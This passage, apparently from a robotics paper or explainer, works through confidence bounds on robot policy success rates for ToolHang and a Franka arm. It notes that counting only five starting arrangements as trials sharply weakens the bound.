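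If nobody tunes the model on the sampled environments, an ordinary test is enough, as it was for the mugs. If a ToolHang policy failed in 262 of 1,000 fresh environments, matching PAC-DP's average, its true failure rate would be below 30% with 99% confidence. On the Franka arm, 50 successes in 50 independent runs would put the success rate above 94% with 95% confidence. But each task had only five different starting arrangements. If each arrangement counts as one trial, five successes show only that the rate is above 55%, at the same confidence.
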